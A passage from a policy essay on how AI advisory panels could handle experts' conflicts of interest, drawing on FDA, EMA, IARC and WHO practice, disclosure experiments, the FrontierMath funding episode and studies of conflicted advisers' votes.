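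In Bero and Grundy's view, a candidate who has called for a halt to AI development has an interest but not a conflict of interest. She explains in her statement why she wants development to stop, the organiser makes sure the panel also includes someone who has argued the opposite, and she takes part in all of the panel's work. If a campaign for a halt pays her salary, that is a financial interest, which she declares under a different question. Under NICE's definition, she would have to declare both her public call for a halt and any office she holds in the campaign.

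Under Guyatt's approach, an expert's role depends on what the panel has to decide. An expert who has published a call to halt AI development can help to estimate how often a model deceives its testers, unless the evidence is her own. If the panel must recommend whether governments should halt development, she would present her case and leave the decision to others, because she has already published her answer.

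The same rule would also remove everyone who has publicly opposed a halt. The recommendation would then fall to people who have never stated a view on the biggest question in their field, perhaps deliberately. Clinical guideline panels avoid this problem because methodologists can grade a drug trial without being experts on the drug. AI policy has no comparable body of agreed methods, and a decision to halt also depends on value judgments that methodologists can't settle.

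For that reason, Bero and Grundy's approach seems better for general positions on AI, and Guyatt's for specific studies and predictions. The candidate should declare her call for a halt, and the organiser should treat it the same way as a declaration that a halt would be a mistake. If she has published a forecast of when AI will become uncontrollable, someone else should summarise it. Many panels can also avoid the hardest version of the question by assessing risks without recommending policy. IARC assesses whether something can cause cancer and makes no recommendations on regulation, so its members' views on regulation have less chance to affect its work.

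### Wording for an AI panel

The questions below combine the choices above. "Listed companies" means the names that the organiser attaches to the form.

| Subject | Question | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and fees | Which listed companies, or trade bodies that represent them, have employed you or paid you for advice, speeches or testimony? How much? | 5 years |
| Research support | Which have given you or your unit money, computing time, API credits or early access to models? What share of the unit's budget was it? | 5 years |
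| Ownership | What shares, options, unvested or promised equity, or patents do you hold that the panel's work could affect? What have you promised the company in return? | Current, however old |
| Evaluations | Have you or your employer tested a listed company's models? Who paid, and could the company block or delay publication? | 5 years |
| Funders | Which funders provide more than 20% of your salary or your unit's budget? | 5 years |
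| Family and colleagues | Do your partner, children or close collaborators have ties of these kinds that you know of? | As above |
| Expected ties | What jobs, grants, fees or investments are you discussing with a listed company? | Now, with updates during service and for an agreed period afterwards |
| Your own work | Which studies, tests or forecasts that the panel may assess did you help to produce? | No limit |
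| Public positions | What have you publicly urged governments or companies to do about AI, and for which organisations? | 5 years |
| Anything else | Could any other fact about you lead a reasonable person to doubt your independence? | No limit |

The panel's staff should answer the same questions, since they often choose the evidence and write the first drafts. IARC requires declarations from its secretariat. Piller studied 28 drug approvals and found that 16 of the FDA medical examiners who worked on them later left for new jobs. Of those 16, 11 went on to work for or advise companies they had recently regulated.

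## Checking declarations and making them public

Experts may leave a declaration form incomplete even when it asks all the right questions. In 2010 a WHO spokesman called the organisation's system "honour-based", and most panels still depend on what experts remember and choose to write down. But a panel of forty people is small enough for its staff to check every form, and publishing the forms lets outsiders check them too.

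### What the staff can check

IARC's staff treat the form as a starting point. According to Cogliano, they read the acknowledgements in an expert's recent papers for signs of research support and search the internet for links to interested groups. They also ask direct questions, such as whether the expert has testified in court on the topic or prepared remarks on it for a government review, work that people may not think of when a form asks about "consulting".

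The staff also look for repeated ties to the same company. An AI researcher might declare a paid talk at a developer's conference, some API credits from that developer and a paper written with two of its employees. Each tie is small, but if such ties recur every year, the researcher has a continuing relationship with the developer.

Some interests arise after the expert has sent in the form, sometimes because of the invitation itself. Cogliano reproduces a letter from a consultant whom the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approached about a conference on its handbook of exposure estimates. The consultant described the conference to a client as a chance to present the client's position on how much fish people eat. The handbook assumed 30 grams a day, and the consultant saw "excellent technical arguments" for 1 to 3 grams, which would make a polluted site look less dangerous. The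 consultant asked for about $15,000 for the first task. A form completed on the day of the invitation would not have mentioned this money, because the consultant had not yet asked for it.

IARC has experts update their declarations at the meeting and reviews them again there. A panel that works online for years has no single meeting like this, so it could ask members to update their declarations every six months and report any new tie within a couple of weeks.

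IARC also has an outsider read the declarations. In 2003 *The Lancet* warned that the mere perception of financial conflicts could destroy IARC's credibility. *Transparency in IARC Monographs* (Cogliano, Baan and colleagues, 2005) describes a new check that IARC agreed two years later with *The Lancet Oncology*, a sister journal of *The Lancet*. Experts at a meeting update their IARC declarations and also fill in the journal's conflict-of-interest form. The journal's editor independently reviews the answers and reports any conflicts beside the published summary of the meeting.

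An expert who leaves a fee off IARC's form can also leave it off the journal's, so this check won't catch someone determined to hide something. But the journal's editor has no need to keep a particular expert on the panel, and IARC does not control what the journal prints about panel members. An AI panel could make the same arrangement with a journal that publishes a summary of its findings, or with a national academy.

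### Comparing declarations with payment records

American medicine has a stronger check. A 2010 law requires drug and device companies to report what they give doctors, and the government publishes the reports in a database called Open Payments. The reports include amounts as small as about $10 (Sah, 2023, *The paradox of disclosure*). Piller used this database to trace payments to former FDA advisers.

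Researchers have also used the public register of company payments to test declarations. In 2018 Cole Wayant and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Oncology*, looked up 344 American cancer specialists who had helped to write reports of drug trials. About a third had not fully disclosed payments from the company that sponsored the trial. The omissions were not necessarily deliberate, and companies also make mistakes in their reports, so a mismatch is a reason to ask the expert about it, not proof of concealment. Still, these specialists knew that anyone could look up the payments, so experts in a field without a register probably disclose no more fully.

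AI has no such register. The closest substitute would be to ask the companies, which have the payment records. With each candidate's consent, the organiser could send the candidate's name to every listed company and ask what money, credits, equity or contracts the person has received in the past five years. If a company refused, the organiser could publish the refusal. Developers would learn who the candidates are before anyone is appointed, but that matters little if the panel is going to publish the names for comment.

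Public sources can fill some of the gaps. Developers' reports on new models often name the outside groups that tested them, many foundations publish their grants, and company registers list directors. But public sources don't reveal a tie that a contract requires to be kept secret, as the next case shows.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, commissioned the problems from dozens of mathematicians and announced the set in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, a record. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, then pointed out that the first four versions of the FrontierMath paper had not mentioned OpenAI. The fifth version, released on the day of the o3 announcement, thanked the company for its support.

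Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to them and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch was holding back. Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to publicly disclose the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but Epoch had not done so systematically. In a reply under the LessWrong post, an Epoch representative called this a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder.

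None of this shows that the score was false. Epoch reported a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was genuine, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI had not seen.

For those six weeks, a search of the paper's acknowledgements would have found nothing. Asking the mathematicians would not have worked well either. The LessWrong post's author believed that some of the paper's named authors had not known about OpenAI's role, and anyone who had not known could honestly have declared no tie to the company. An organiser would have had to ask Epoch, which was not free to name OpenAI. WHO's rule would have helped, because it requires people bound by confidentiality to report at least that a conflict may exist.

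The funding was only part of the problem, because OpenAI also had most of the answers to a test on which it reported its own score. The declaration form should therefore ask who owns a test and who can see its answers. A panel should ask the same about every benchmark it cites, even if no panel member worked on it.

Epoch promised to do better, and its current list of funders is a good model for other organisations. Epoch AI's *Funders* gives dates for donations of $70,000 or more and amounts for nearly all of them. About $48 million of the roughly $50 million with stated amounts came from Coefficient Giving, a foundation that gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. Anyone checking a panel member from Epoch could find this link to Anthropic in a few minutes.

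Epoch also lists its contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but without the sums, and may leave out contracts worth less than $30,000. It discloses that it invests some of its money in semiconductor and AI shares. A government panel could require a similar page, including the sums, from every organisation that employs one of the panel's members or supplies a test the panel relies on. Once a few panels had done this, the pages would form a partial register.

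### Three ways to publish

Tucker and colleagues describe three models. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' individual declaration forms. WHO discloses members' interests before meetings and in its reports. The IPCC keeps the forms confidential and has a standing committee review them.

If the organiser publishes individual forms, journalists, campaigners and rival companies will check them for free, and some of these readers know things that the staff don't. Corporate Europe Observatory could check EFSA's experts only because EFSA publishes their declarations. Because the European Medicines Agency also has rules on which interests bar experts from which roles, readers of its database can judge whether it followed them. Experts give up some privacy and may attract abuse, and some good candidates may decline for that reason. Publishing sums in bands and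 leaving out relatives' names would reduce these problems.

WHO publishes less about each person but consults the public earlier. WHO's *Public notice of proposed second term members of Scientific Advisory Group* (2026) named 24 people proposed for its group on the origins of new pathogens. It appeared on 27 April and gave the public two weeks to comment. WHO treats the comments as confidential and as part of its conflict-of-interest assessment. It may discuss them with the expert without revealing who sent them. WHO has used the same procedure for other groups, including its advisers on antimicrobial resistance.

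The Fineberg review recommended that WHO hold a comment period like this and publish members' relationships, but the 2026 notice gives only their jobs, employers and countries of origin. Members of the public can tell WHO about ties they already know of, but they can't check whether an expert's declaration is complete because they can't see it. The notice also invites comments on "the two new individuals", although it lists 24, which suggests that someone reused an older text.

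Comment periods may be better at showing who is missing from a panel. In 2021, after consulting on the first list for the same group, WHO reopened applications for three days, the South China Morning Post reported. It wanted more people from fields such as ethics, social science and biosafety, because most of the proposed members came from the health sciences.

WHO can also release more detail than its summaries give. Under the declaration form that IARC uses, the Director may release an expert's full answers, after consulting the expert, if someone questions the objectivity of the work. This seems a reasonable compromise, although the body whose work is being questioned decides whether to release the answers.

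The IPCC's confidential model protects experts best, and they may write more freely when only a committee will read their declarations. But readers then have to trust the committee, which is hard to ask of them when the panel is new.

For an AI panel, it seems best to publish each proposed member's form and the organiser's decision about each interest, then wait two weeks before appointing them. Organisers who worry about lobbying can copy IARC. Before a meeting, it posts the members' names with a request not to contact them, asks members to report any approach, and promises to publicise any attempt to influence the meeting. Lobbyists therefore risk public embarrassment, which they did not under WHO's secrecy in 2009.

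### How disclosure affects the adviser

Publishing interests lets outsiders check them, but it may also change the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* with 147 students and six jars of coins. Some students, the estimators, saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, then guessed its value, and earned more for accurate guesses. The others, the advisers, examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator.

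The experiment had three versions. In the first, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and the estimator learned this in only one of them. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the jars' actual average value as $18.16.

| Advisers' incentive | Average advice | Advice above the adviser's own private estimate | Average size of the estimator's error |
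|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $0.82 | $5.25 |
| High guesses, kept secret | $20.16 | $3.32 | $5.14 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $7.10 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators discounted the advice somewhat more once they knew about the incentive, but not enough to offset the added exaggeration, so their guesses became less accurate.

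Cain and his colleagues suggest two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice. They may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing.

Cain acknowledges a flaw in the design. People tended to underestimate the jars' value, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth by accident. The next experiment used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which people estimated more accurately, and paired each adviser with the same estimator throughout. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a secret incentive to push the price up suggested about $236,000, and those who had to disclose that incentive suggested about $255,000.

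*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reported the house experiment, and Sah repeated it in 2019. Both studies found that disclosure made the advice more biased. Neither found much effect on the estimators' guesses, but when Sah pooled the two, estimators earned less with disclosure than without it.

Other experiments have not found the effect. Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found that advisers deceived as often with disclosure as without it and did not consider deception more acceptable after disclosing. Sah's other work may explain some of the disagreement. She found that disclosure reminds advisers of the norms around them, so it improved advice where the norm was to put the client first and worsened it where the norm was self-interest.

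In all the coin and house experiments, advisers could not refuse their conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) also tested advisers who could. Advisers saw a grid of dots, knew how many were filled in, and advised someone who could see only a small corner. When advisers had no choice about the conflict, disclosure increased bias, as in the earlier experiments. They overstated the number by an average of about 92 dots with disclosure and 29 without.

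When advisers could choose their payment, 63% took the conflicted one if it would stay secret, but 33% did if they had to disclose it. With disclosure, the average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of recipients who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%. In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, disclosure cut the share who took the conflicted payment from 39% to 16%. Those who took it overstated by about 145 dots whether or not they had to disclose it, so disclosure improved the advice by reducing the number of conflicted advisers rather than their bias.

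An expert who fills in a disclosure form in 2027 can't go back and refuse a consultancy she accepted in 2024. Sah argues that professionals in general are more likely to avoid a conflict if they know beforehand that they will have to disclose it. A government that expects to set up AI panels for years should therefore announce now that it will publish members' ties from the previous five years. Researchers who hope to serve could then take that into account when a developer offers them work.

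### How disclosure affects the people who receive the advice

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who hears it. In one experiment that Sah reviews, a man on a ferry offered passengers either $5 or a lottery ticket worth less on average for filling in a survey. When he recommended the lottery, 20% chose it. When he added that he would receive a bonus if they did, they trusted him less, but 42% chose it. Passengers said they did not want to imply that he was biased or to cost him his bonus.

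People felt less pressure to follow the advice when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict. In another experiment, 84% of people followed bad advice when the adviser told them about the conflict in person, compared with 52% when they learned of it from a third party. They trusted the advice about equally little in both cases.

Panel members are in a similar position to the ferry passengers, because they hear about a colleague's interest face to face and then work with that colleague for months. An AI panel should therefore probably have its secretariat announce members' interests, preferably in writing and before the discussion.

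Readers of a report feel less of that pressure, but they may mistake a disclosed interest for a sign of expertise. Sah and two colleagues analysed more than 250 conversations between surgeons and men with early prostate cancer. Of the patients whose surgeon admitted a bias towards surgery, 71% had an operation, compared with 26% of the others. In a randomised version with a filmed actor, the figures were 74% and 65%, and viewers who heard the admission trusted the surgeon's expertise more. Readers could likewise take "advises Google DeepMind" as a credential. A published summary should name the company and explain which findings the interest could affect.

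Disclosure can also reduce trust too much. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, studied how it harms advisers who give good advice. A panel could face the same problem if readers dismiss a sound finding because one of the panel's forty members has declared an interest.

Most people, though, don't seem to use the information. In a trial with about 1,900 patients, the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, sent some of them a letter before their appointment about their doctor's industry ties worth $20,000 or more. Afterwards 57% of patients knew about the ties, but they trusted their doctors as much as the other patients did and kept as many appointments. In another study that Sah cites, only 8% of participants managed to find their own doctor on a public website of payments. A panel's published declarations are likewise most useful to journalists,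 officials and researchers, who know what to look for.

### From the laboratory to the panel

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the experiments in which disclosure helped are poor guides to real life. In several of them, advisers knew the true value within a narrow range and gave answers outside it, so they were lying. Recipients could find this out or punish them. Real experts mostly face uncertain questions and believe what they say. Cain was defending his own earlier experiments, so he had an intellectual interest in the answer, but the argument fits AI risk well. If a panel has to judge how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, honest members may give very different answers, and years may pass before anyone knows who was right.

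In other ways, a panel is a better setting for disclosure than a laboratory. The students gave their advice anonymously and were paid according to how far they misled one stranger. Panel members put their names to a report that colleagues have edited, and their careers depend partly on what those colleagues think of them. These conditions should weaken moral licensing and strengthen professional norms, but this is a guess, because no one has run the experiment on a real panel.

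Some of the laboratory evidence probably carries over to any setting. Cain's dissertation also describes a test in which 112 students guessed quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some were warned that the person making the suggestion wanted them to guess high or low. The suggestions strongly pulled the students' answers toward them, and the warnings made no significant difference. When an AI panel wants to estimate a risk, the members without conflicts should therefore write down their own figures before an expert with a declared interest gives one.

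## Deciding who is excluded and who gets a waiver

Once staff have checked an expert's declaration, they must decide what that expert may do. Two drug regulators do this routinely. The FDA judges each adviser's ties before each meeting and can grant a waiver to someone it needs, while the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, looks up each tie in a published grid.

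### The FDA's procedure

The FDA has about 30 committees of outside experts. They meet in public and often vote on questions such as whether the agency should approve a new drug, though the agency makes the final decision. Most members are special government employees, so the criminal law that bars officials from matters affecting their own finances applies to them too. In *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the FDA applies that law:

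1. Staff choose the meeting's topic, decide what expertise it needs and invite members.
2. Each member declares interests linked to the topic. These include investments, jobs, consulting and grants, even those still under negotiation, and the interests of a spouse, dependent child or business partner. Paid talks and court testimony count if they took place in the past 12 months.
3. Ethics officials look for interests that the meeting could affect. They also look for "appearance issues", such as a close relationship with one of the parties, that could make a reasonable person doubt the member's impartiality.
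4. If officials find either problem, they recuse the member or seek permission for the member to take part.

FDA's *Public Availability of Advisory Committee Members' Financial Interest Information and Waivers* (2014) treats an employer's interests as the member's own, so a professor has a conflict if the meeting could affect her university's finances, even if she has no part in the university's financial arrangement.

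The FDA takes declarations on trust. Officials told GAO that they don't consult other sources because they consider them unreliable or not directly relevant. That is hard to defend when they could look up payments to doctors in Open Payments.

The FDA can waive a financial conflict if the interest is too small to be likely to affect the member's work. For part-time advisers on these committees, it can also grant a waiver if the need for the person outweighs the potential conflict, so someone with a large financial tie could serve if their expertise were valuable enough.

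In January 2025, for example, the FDA let a member with shares in two competing firms, worth between $25,000 and $50,000, join a meeting on an injection for leg pain caused by a slipped disc. The agency said the committee needed the member's expertise and that the shares made up less than 5% of the member's investments outside property.

The FDA must publish each waiver at least 15 days before the meeting, unless it learns of the conflict too late to do so. The notice gives the type and size of the interest and the reasons for the waiver. The agency's template also has spaces for the company's name, whether it makes the product under review or a competing one, and any limit on the member, such as not being allowed to vote. Members who refuse to let their waiver be published can't take part.

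The FDA gave 123 permissions for appearance issues between fiscal years 2018 and 2024 and published none of them. Officials say federal ethics rules generally prohibit publication. Many ties in AI would fall into this category, such as unpaid work with a developer's staff or a seat on the board of a charity that a developer funds. An AI panel should publish its reasons for accepting these ties as well.

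### Capping waivers

In the early 2000s the FDA automatically excluded advisers only if they had more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their net worth, invested in an affected company. In 2007 Congress passed a law that lowered the permitted rate of waivers each year, to 75% of the 2007 rate by fiscal year 2012. FDA (2008) then generally excluded any member whose disqualifying interests, including those of a spouse and minor children, totaled more than $50,000, "regardless of the need for her expertise". This limit did not apply to a university's interests.

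Two studies that GAO reviewed found that waivers became rarer between 1997 and 2011 or 2012, and linked the fall since late 2008 to the law. The cap may not explain the whole decline, since FDA staff could also have invited fewer people with ties or treated more ties as appearance issues. A cap is also flawed because it counts a trivial shareholding and a lucrative consultancy as one waiver each, and it could force staff to turn away someone they need late in the year because they granted many waivers earlier.

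Congress removed the cap in 2012, along with a requirement that the member's expertise be "essential". Waivers did not surge afterward, and from fiscal year 2015 to 2024 no more than about 4% of participants received one in any year.

The FDA's decisions on conflicts and waivers are now easier to see than its method for reaching them. The agency used to publish a ten-step procedure for deciding whether a member had a conflict and whether to waive it. It withdrew the procedure in 2019 to update it for the 2012 law, and by March 2026 had not published a replacement. GAO asked the FDA to set a timetable and to publish its current method in the meantime, and the health department agreed. Until the FDA does so, candidates can read the legal tests but can't tell how officials would apply them.

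### The EMA's grid

The EMA's decisions are much easier to predict. Under the policy it has applied since May 2025, what an expert may do depends on the type of interest, when it ended, and the role the expert would have (European Medicines Agency, 2024).

Direct interests include jobs, consulting, shares and personal fees. Indirect interests include running a company's trial at one site, a company grant, made through an institution, that supports the expert's work, and direct interests of a spouse, parent or child. Experts file a declaration every year. The EMA's system sorts it automatically into "direct", "indirect" or "none", and staff then apply the grid. The table below is a simplified version of the grid for interests in drug companies. A rapporteur is the member who leads the assessment of a medicine.

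| Tie to a drug company | Committee chair | Rapporteur | Ordinary member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works for it, advises it or owns its shares now | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Left a job there within the past 3 years | Barred | Can't lead on any of its medicines | Takes no part on its medicines |
| Advised it on one medicine within the past 3 years | Barred | Can't lead on that medicine or others for the same condition | Takes no part on that medicine |
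| Runs one of its trials now | Barred | Can't lead on that medicine or others for the same condition | Takes no part on that medicine or others for the same condition |
| It funds the expert's work through an institution now | Steps aside for its medicines | Can't lead on its medicines | Takes full part |
| A close relative works for it or owns its shares now | Steps aside for its medicines | Can't lead on its medicines | Takes no part on its medicines |
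| Sold its shares, or the grant has ended | Takes full part | Takes full part | Takes full part |

The EMA's grid sets no minimum shareholding, so a single share bars an expert, but selling it restores full participation at once. A former employee has to wait three years. The difference makes sense if selling shares ends the interest, while loyalties and ties to old colleagues remain after someone leaves a job. Former staff of AI developers would often be barred for longer, because they may hold shares in a private company that they can't easily sell, and the EMA's approach would treat those shares as a current interest until they were sold.

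The rule in the grants row is the weakest for AI. It lets an ordinary member whose laboratory relies on a company's funding discuss and vote on that company's product. That may be tolerable in a medical school with dozens of funders, but an AI laboratory may depend on one developer for most of its computing. An AI panel should therefore keep even ordinary members out of decisions about a developer that supplies a large share of their unit's budget. The 20% threshold suggested earlier for declaring funders would also work here.

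Two of the EMA's other rules would transfer well to AI panels. The EMA counts contractors that do research or regulatory work for drug companies as drug companies. Under the same rule, an AI panel would treat a firm that developers pay to run their safety tests as part of the industry. Members must also tell the EMA as soon as they intend to take a job with a company, even if they have not signed a contract, and the agency then stops all their EMA work. This rule covers the period when a member is looking for a job in industry, but not payments received after service.

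The EMA's policy has no equivalent of the FDA's waiver. If only a few people have the necessary knowledge and all of them have disqualifying ties, the EMA can invite one to testify, but that person takes no part in the deliberations or conclusions.

A grid lets experts work out the result before they apply, and makes it harder for staff to quietly make exceptions for a well-known expert. But it treats a few inherited shares the same as a salary. The FDA can distinguish between the two, but it weighs much of this out of public view. An AI panel could use a grid for ordinary cases and allow exceptions only through published waivers that state the reasons and the amounts involved.

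### How advisers with ties voted

FDA advisory committee votes are public, so researchers can compare how members with and without financial ties vote. Lurie and colleagues (*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, 2006) read the transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one voting participant declared a conflict. The FDA recused members in only about 1% of cases.

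The analysis of votes covered 76 meetings, each with a yes-or-no question on a specific drug, and compared members who sat in the same meeting and heard the same evidence. Members with any conflict were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug as members without one (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). Oddly, the link was clearest for members with ties to a *competitor* of the drug's maker, who were 1.20 times as likely to vote for it (1.12 to 1.28). Members with ties to the maker itself were 0.74 times as likely to vote for it, but we can conclude almost nothing from this estimate because it came from only 11 meetings and its interval ran from 0.39 to 1.39.

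Lurie and his colleagues then recounted the votes without the members who had conflicts. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but the majority did not change sides at any of them. The study came from Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure and might have hoped for a stronger result.

However, a majority can depend on members with industry ties. The study did not include a 2005 meeting on three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. At that meeting, members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

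Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analyzed far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members with ties only to the company whose product was under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor as members with no ties (p = 0.03). For members who also had ties to its competitors, the odds ratio was 1.16, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48). If members with no ties had a 50% chance of voting in the company's favor, an odds ratio of 1.49 would mean a chance of about 60% for members tied only to that company.

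The largest increase was for members who had served on an advisory board for that company alone. Their odds were 4.97 times as high, which would raise an even chance to 83%. Estimates for such a narrow group are often too high, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) reports similar patterns for members who owned part of the company or gave paid talks for it alone. Two earlier studies, one of them commissioned by the FDA, had found no significant link between ties and votes.

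Lurie's team found the effect among people with ties to competitors, but Pham-Kanter did not. Her result is more credible because her sample was larger, and it suggests that dependence on one company matters more than contact with industry in general.

The FDA evidence should not reassure an AI panel about members who advise several developers. The FDA committees voted on one company's product at a time, so a member's other clients might lose from a yes vote. When an AI panel advises on whether all developers should submit their models for testing, a member's clients all have the same stake. Multiple ties might therefore be less worrying when a panel is assessing one model than when it is assessing the industry.

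### Evidence beyond the FDA

*Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) pooled research on four kinds of medical advice. A relative risk above 1 means that documents whose authors had financial conflicts recommended the drug or device more often.

| Type of advice | Documents compared | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
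|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces, such as editorials | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four combined | All of the above | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

Each of the four intervals includes 1, so none of the results alone rules out no difference. The combined result does, but the researchers decided to combine the four types only after planning the review. All four estimates point the same way, which is some evidence of a difference. Opinion pieces have the highest estimate, perhaps because a single author has more freedom than a committee, but the interval is too wide to be sure.

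The review also included one study of a non-financial interest. Guidelines with radiologists among their authors were 2.10 times as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening, but the study covered only 12 guidelines and the interval was 0.92 to 4.77. Nejstgaard's team concluded that the effect of non-financial conflicts was uncertain. Lisa Bero, a member of the team, had co-written one of the included studies, so she took no part in selecting or assessing studies. An AI panel could adopt the same rule.

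In a newer review of 18 studies of the FDA alone, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand found mixed evidence of a link between members' conflicts and their votes. The link was much stronger for members of the public who spoke at the meetings. Those with financial conflicts had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony.

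### Why the link does not show that money moved votes

A company choosing which doctors to pay as advisers will prefer those who already think well of its drug, and they would probably have voted for it without the fee. The odd result for competitors fits this explanation, since a consultant to a rival gains nothing obvious from approving the drug. Lurie and his colleagues suggested that any conflict of interest might be a sign of a friendlier attitude to industry.

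A doctor's specialty can produce the same pattern. A heart specialist sees patients who have run out of treatments, which may make her more willing to accept a drug's risks. Makers of heart drugs are also likely to hire her. Comparing documents makes the problem worse, because two guidelines may cover different drugs for different patients. Nejstgaard's team found a risk of this kind of confounding in 15 of the 21 studies they reviewed.

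Other problems could hide a real effect. The FDA removes some of the people with the largest conflicts before the vote, so researchers see only the ties that officials found acceptable. A persuasive member with a conflict might also win over colleagues who have none, so that both groups vote alike. To check for this, Lurie's team tested whether meetings with more conflicts favoured the drug more often, and found no relationship. All of these studies also depend on what members declared.

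To separate influence from selection, a researcher would need to follow the same experts before and after they took a company's money, or assign consultancies at random. Which explanation is right affects which rule works. If money changes judgement, selling shares or waiting three years should help. If companies mostly pay people who already agree with them, those people will still hold the same opinions after the waiting period, and the organiser needs people with other views on the panel.

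The evidence supports a modest estimate of the average effect but doesn't establish its cause. An organiser can exclude someone without knowing the cause, because the risk is reason enough. But it would be false to tell an excluded expert that research proves she would have voted in her sponsor's favour.

### Industry, patient and consumer seats

Many FDA committees also have a nonvoting member who openly represents industry and is exempt from the conflict-of-interest requirements. In April 2025 the FDA announced that employees of regulated companies would no longer serve as official members "where statutorily allowed", although they could still attend. According to MedTech Dive, Marty Makary, then the commissioner, planned to replace them with patients and family caregivers.

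The qualification about statutes matters because federal law requires an industry representative on the committees that consider new drugs. Genevieve Kanter, who published the 2014 voting study as Pham-Kanter, said in BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won't 'Move the Needle Much'* that a 1997 law had been read as requiring one on every newly created committee. She guessed that the change might affect only older committees.

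Makary's directive also depended on who ran the agency. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that by July 2026 an acting commissioner was backtracking on some of his predecessor's policies. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported another change of leadership in December. An AI panel's exclusion rules will last longer if they are written into the law or charter that creates the panel.

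Replacing industry representatives with patients may not reduce industry's influence. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. They searched the web for each patient or consumer representative's work with advocacy groups, then checked the groups' reports and websites for drug company donations in the same year.

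At 38% of the meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in a group that took drug company money. At 10.7% of them, the group had received money from the company whose product the committee was reviewing. For the nervous system drugs committee, consumer representatives with ties to funded groups attended 89% of meetings. These figures are probably underestimates, because the researchers counted a group as unfunded whenever they could not identify its donors.

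Committees often did not disclose these links at the meeting, and the FDA may not always have known about them. The agency's form covers them in a section headed "Other Involvements", which makes up about 2% of the form and doesn't explicitly mention advocacy groups. When officials did know about a tie, they could treat it as an appearance issue and permit it without telling the public.

Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the donations affected votes. A patient may support a drug because she needs it, and advocacy groups often have few other sources of money. But patient and consumer representatives can vote, whereas the industry representative can't and is openly identified as speaking for industry. Replacing the industry representative with a patient or consumer representative could therefore make industry influence on a committee harder to see. An AI panel that reserves seats for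 digital-rights or safety groups should use the same declaration form and grid for them as for professors.

Exclusion rules aimed at company staff can miss people with other stakes in a decision. Perrone (2026) reported in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* that a panel on easing restrictions on several unapproved drugs would include people who promoted those drugs. RAPS reported that FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest before the meeting.

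### The case for excluding everyone

In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued to the European Commission for a conflict-free AI panel. It quoted David Michaels, who ran the US workplace safety agency for longer than anyone else and wrote *Doubt Is Their Product*, a book on how companies attack inconvenient science. Michaels says that "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated."

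Excluding people with conflicts has several advantages over the alternatives. A recused member can still discuss the matter informally with colleagues, and officials deciding on a waiver may want a famous expert on the panel. The coin experiments suggest that disclosure can make advisers more biased. Exclusion doesn't require anyone to judge a candidate's character, and it gives a losing company one less thing to attack.

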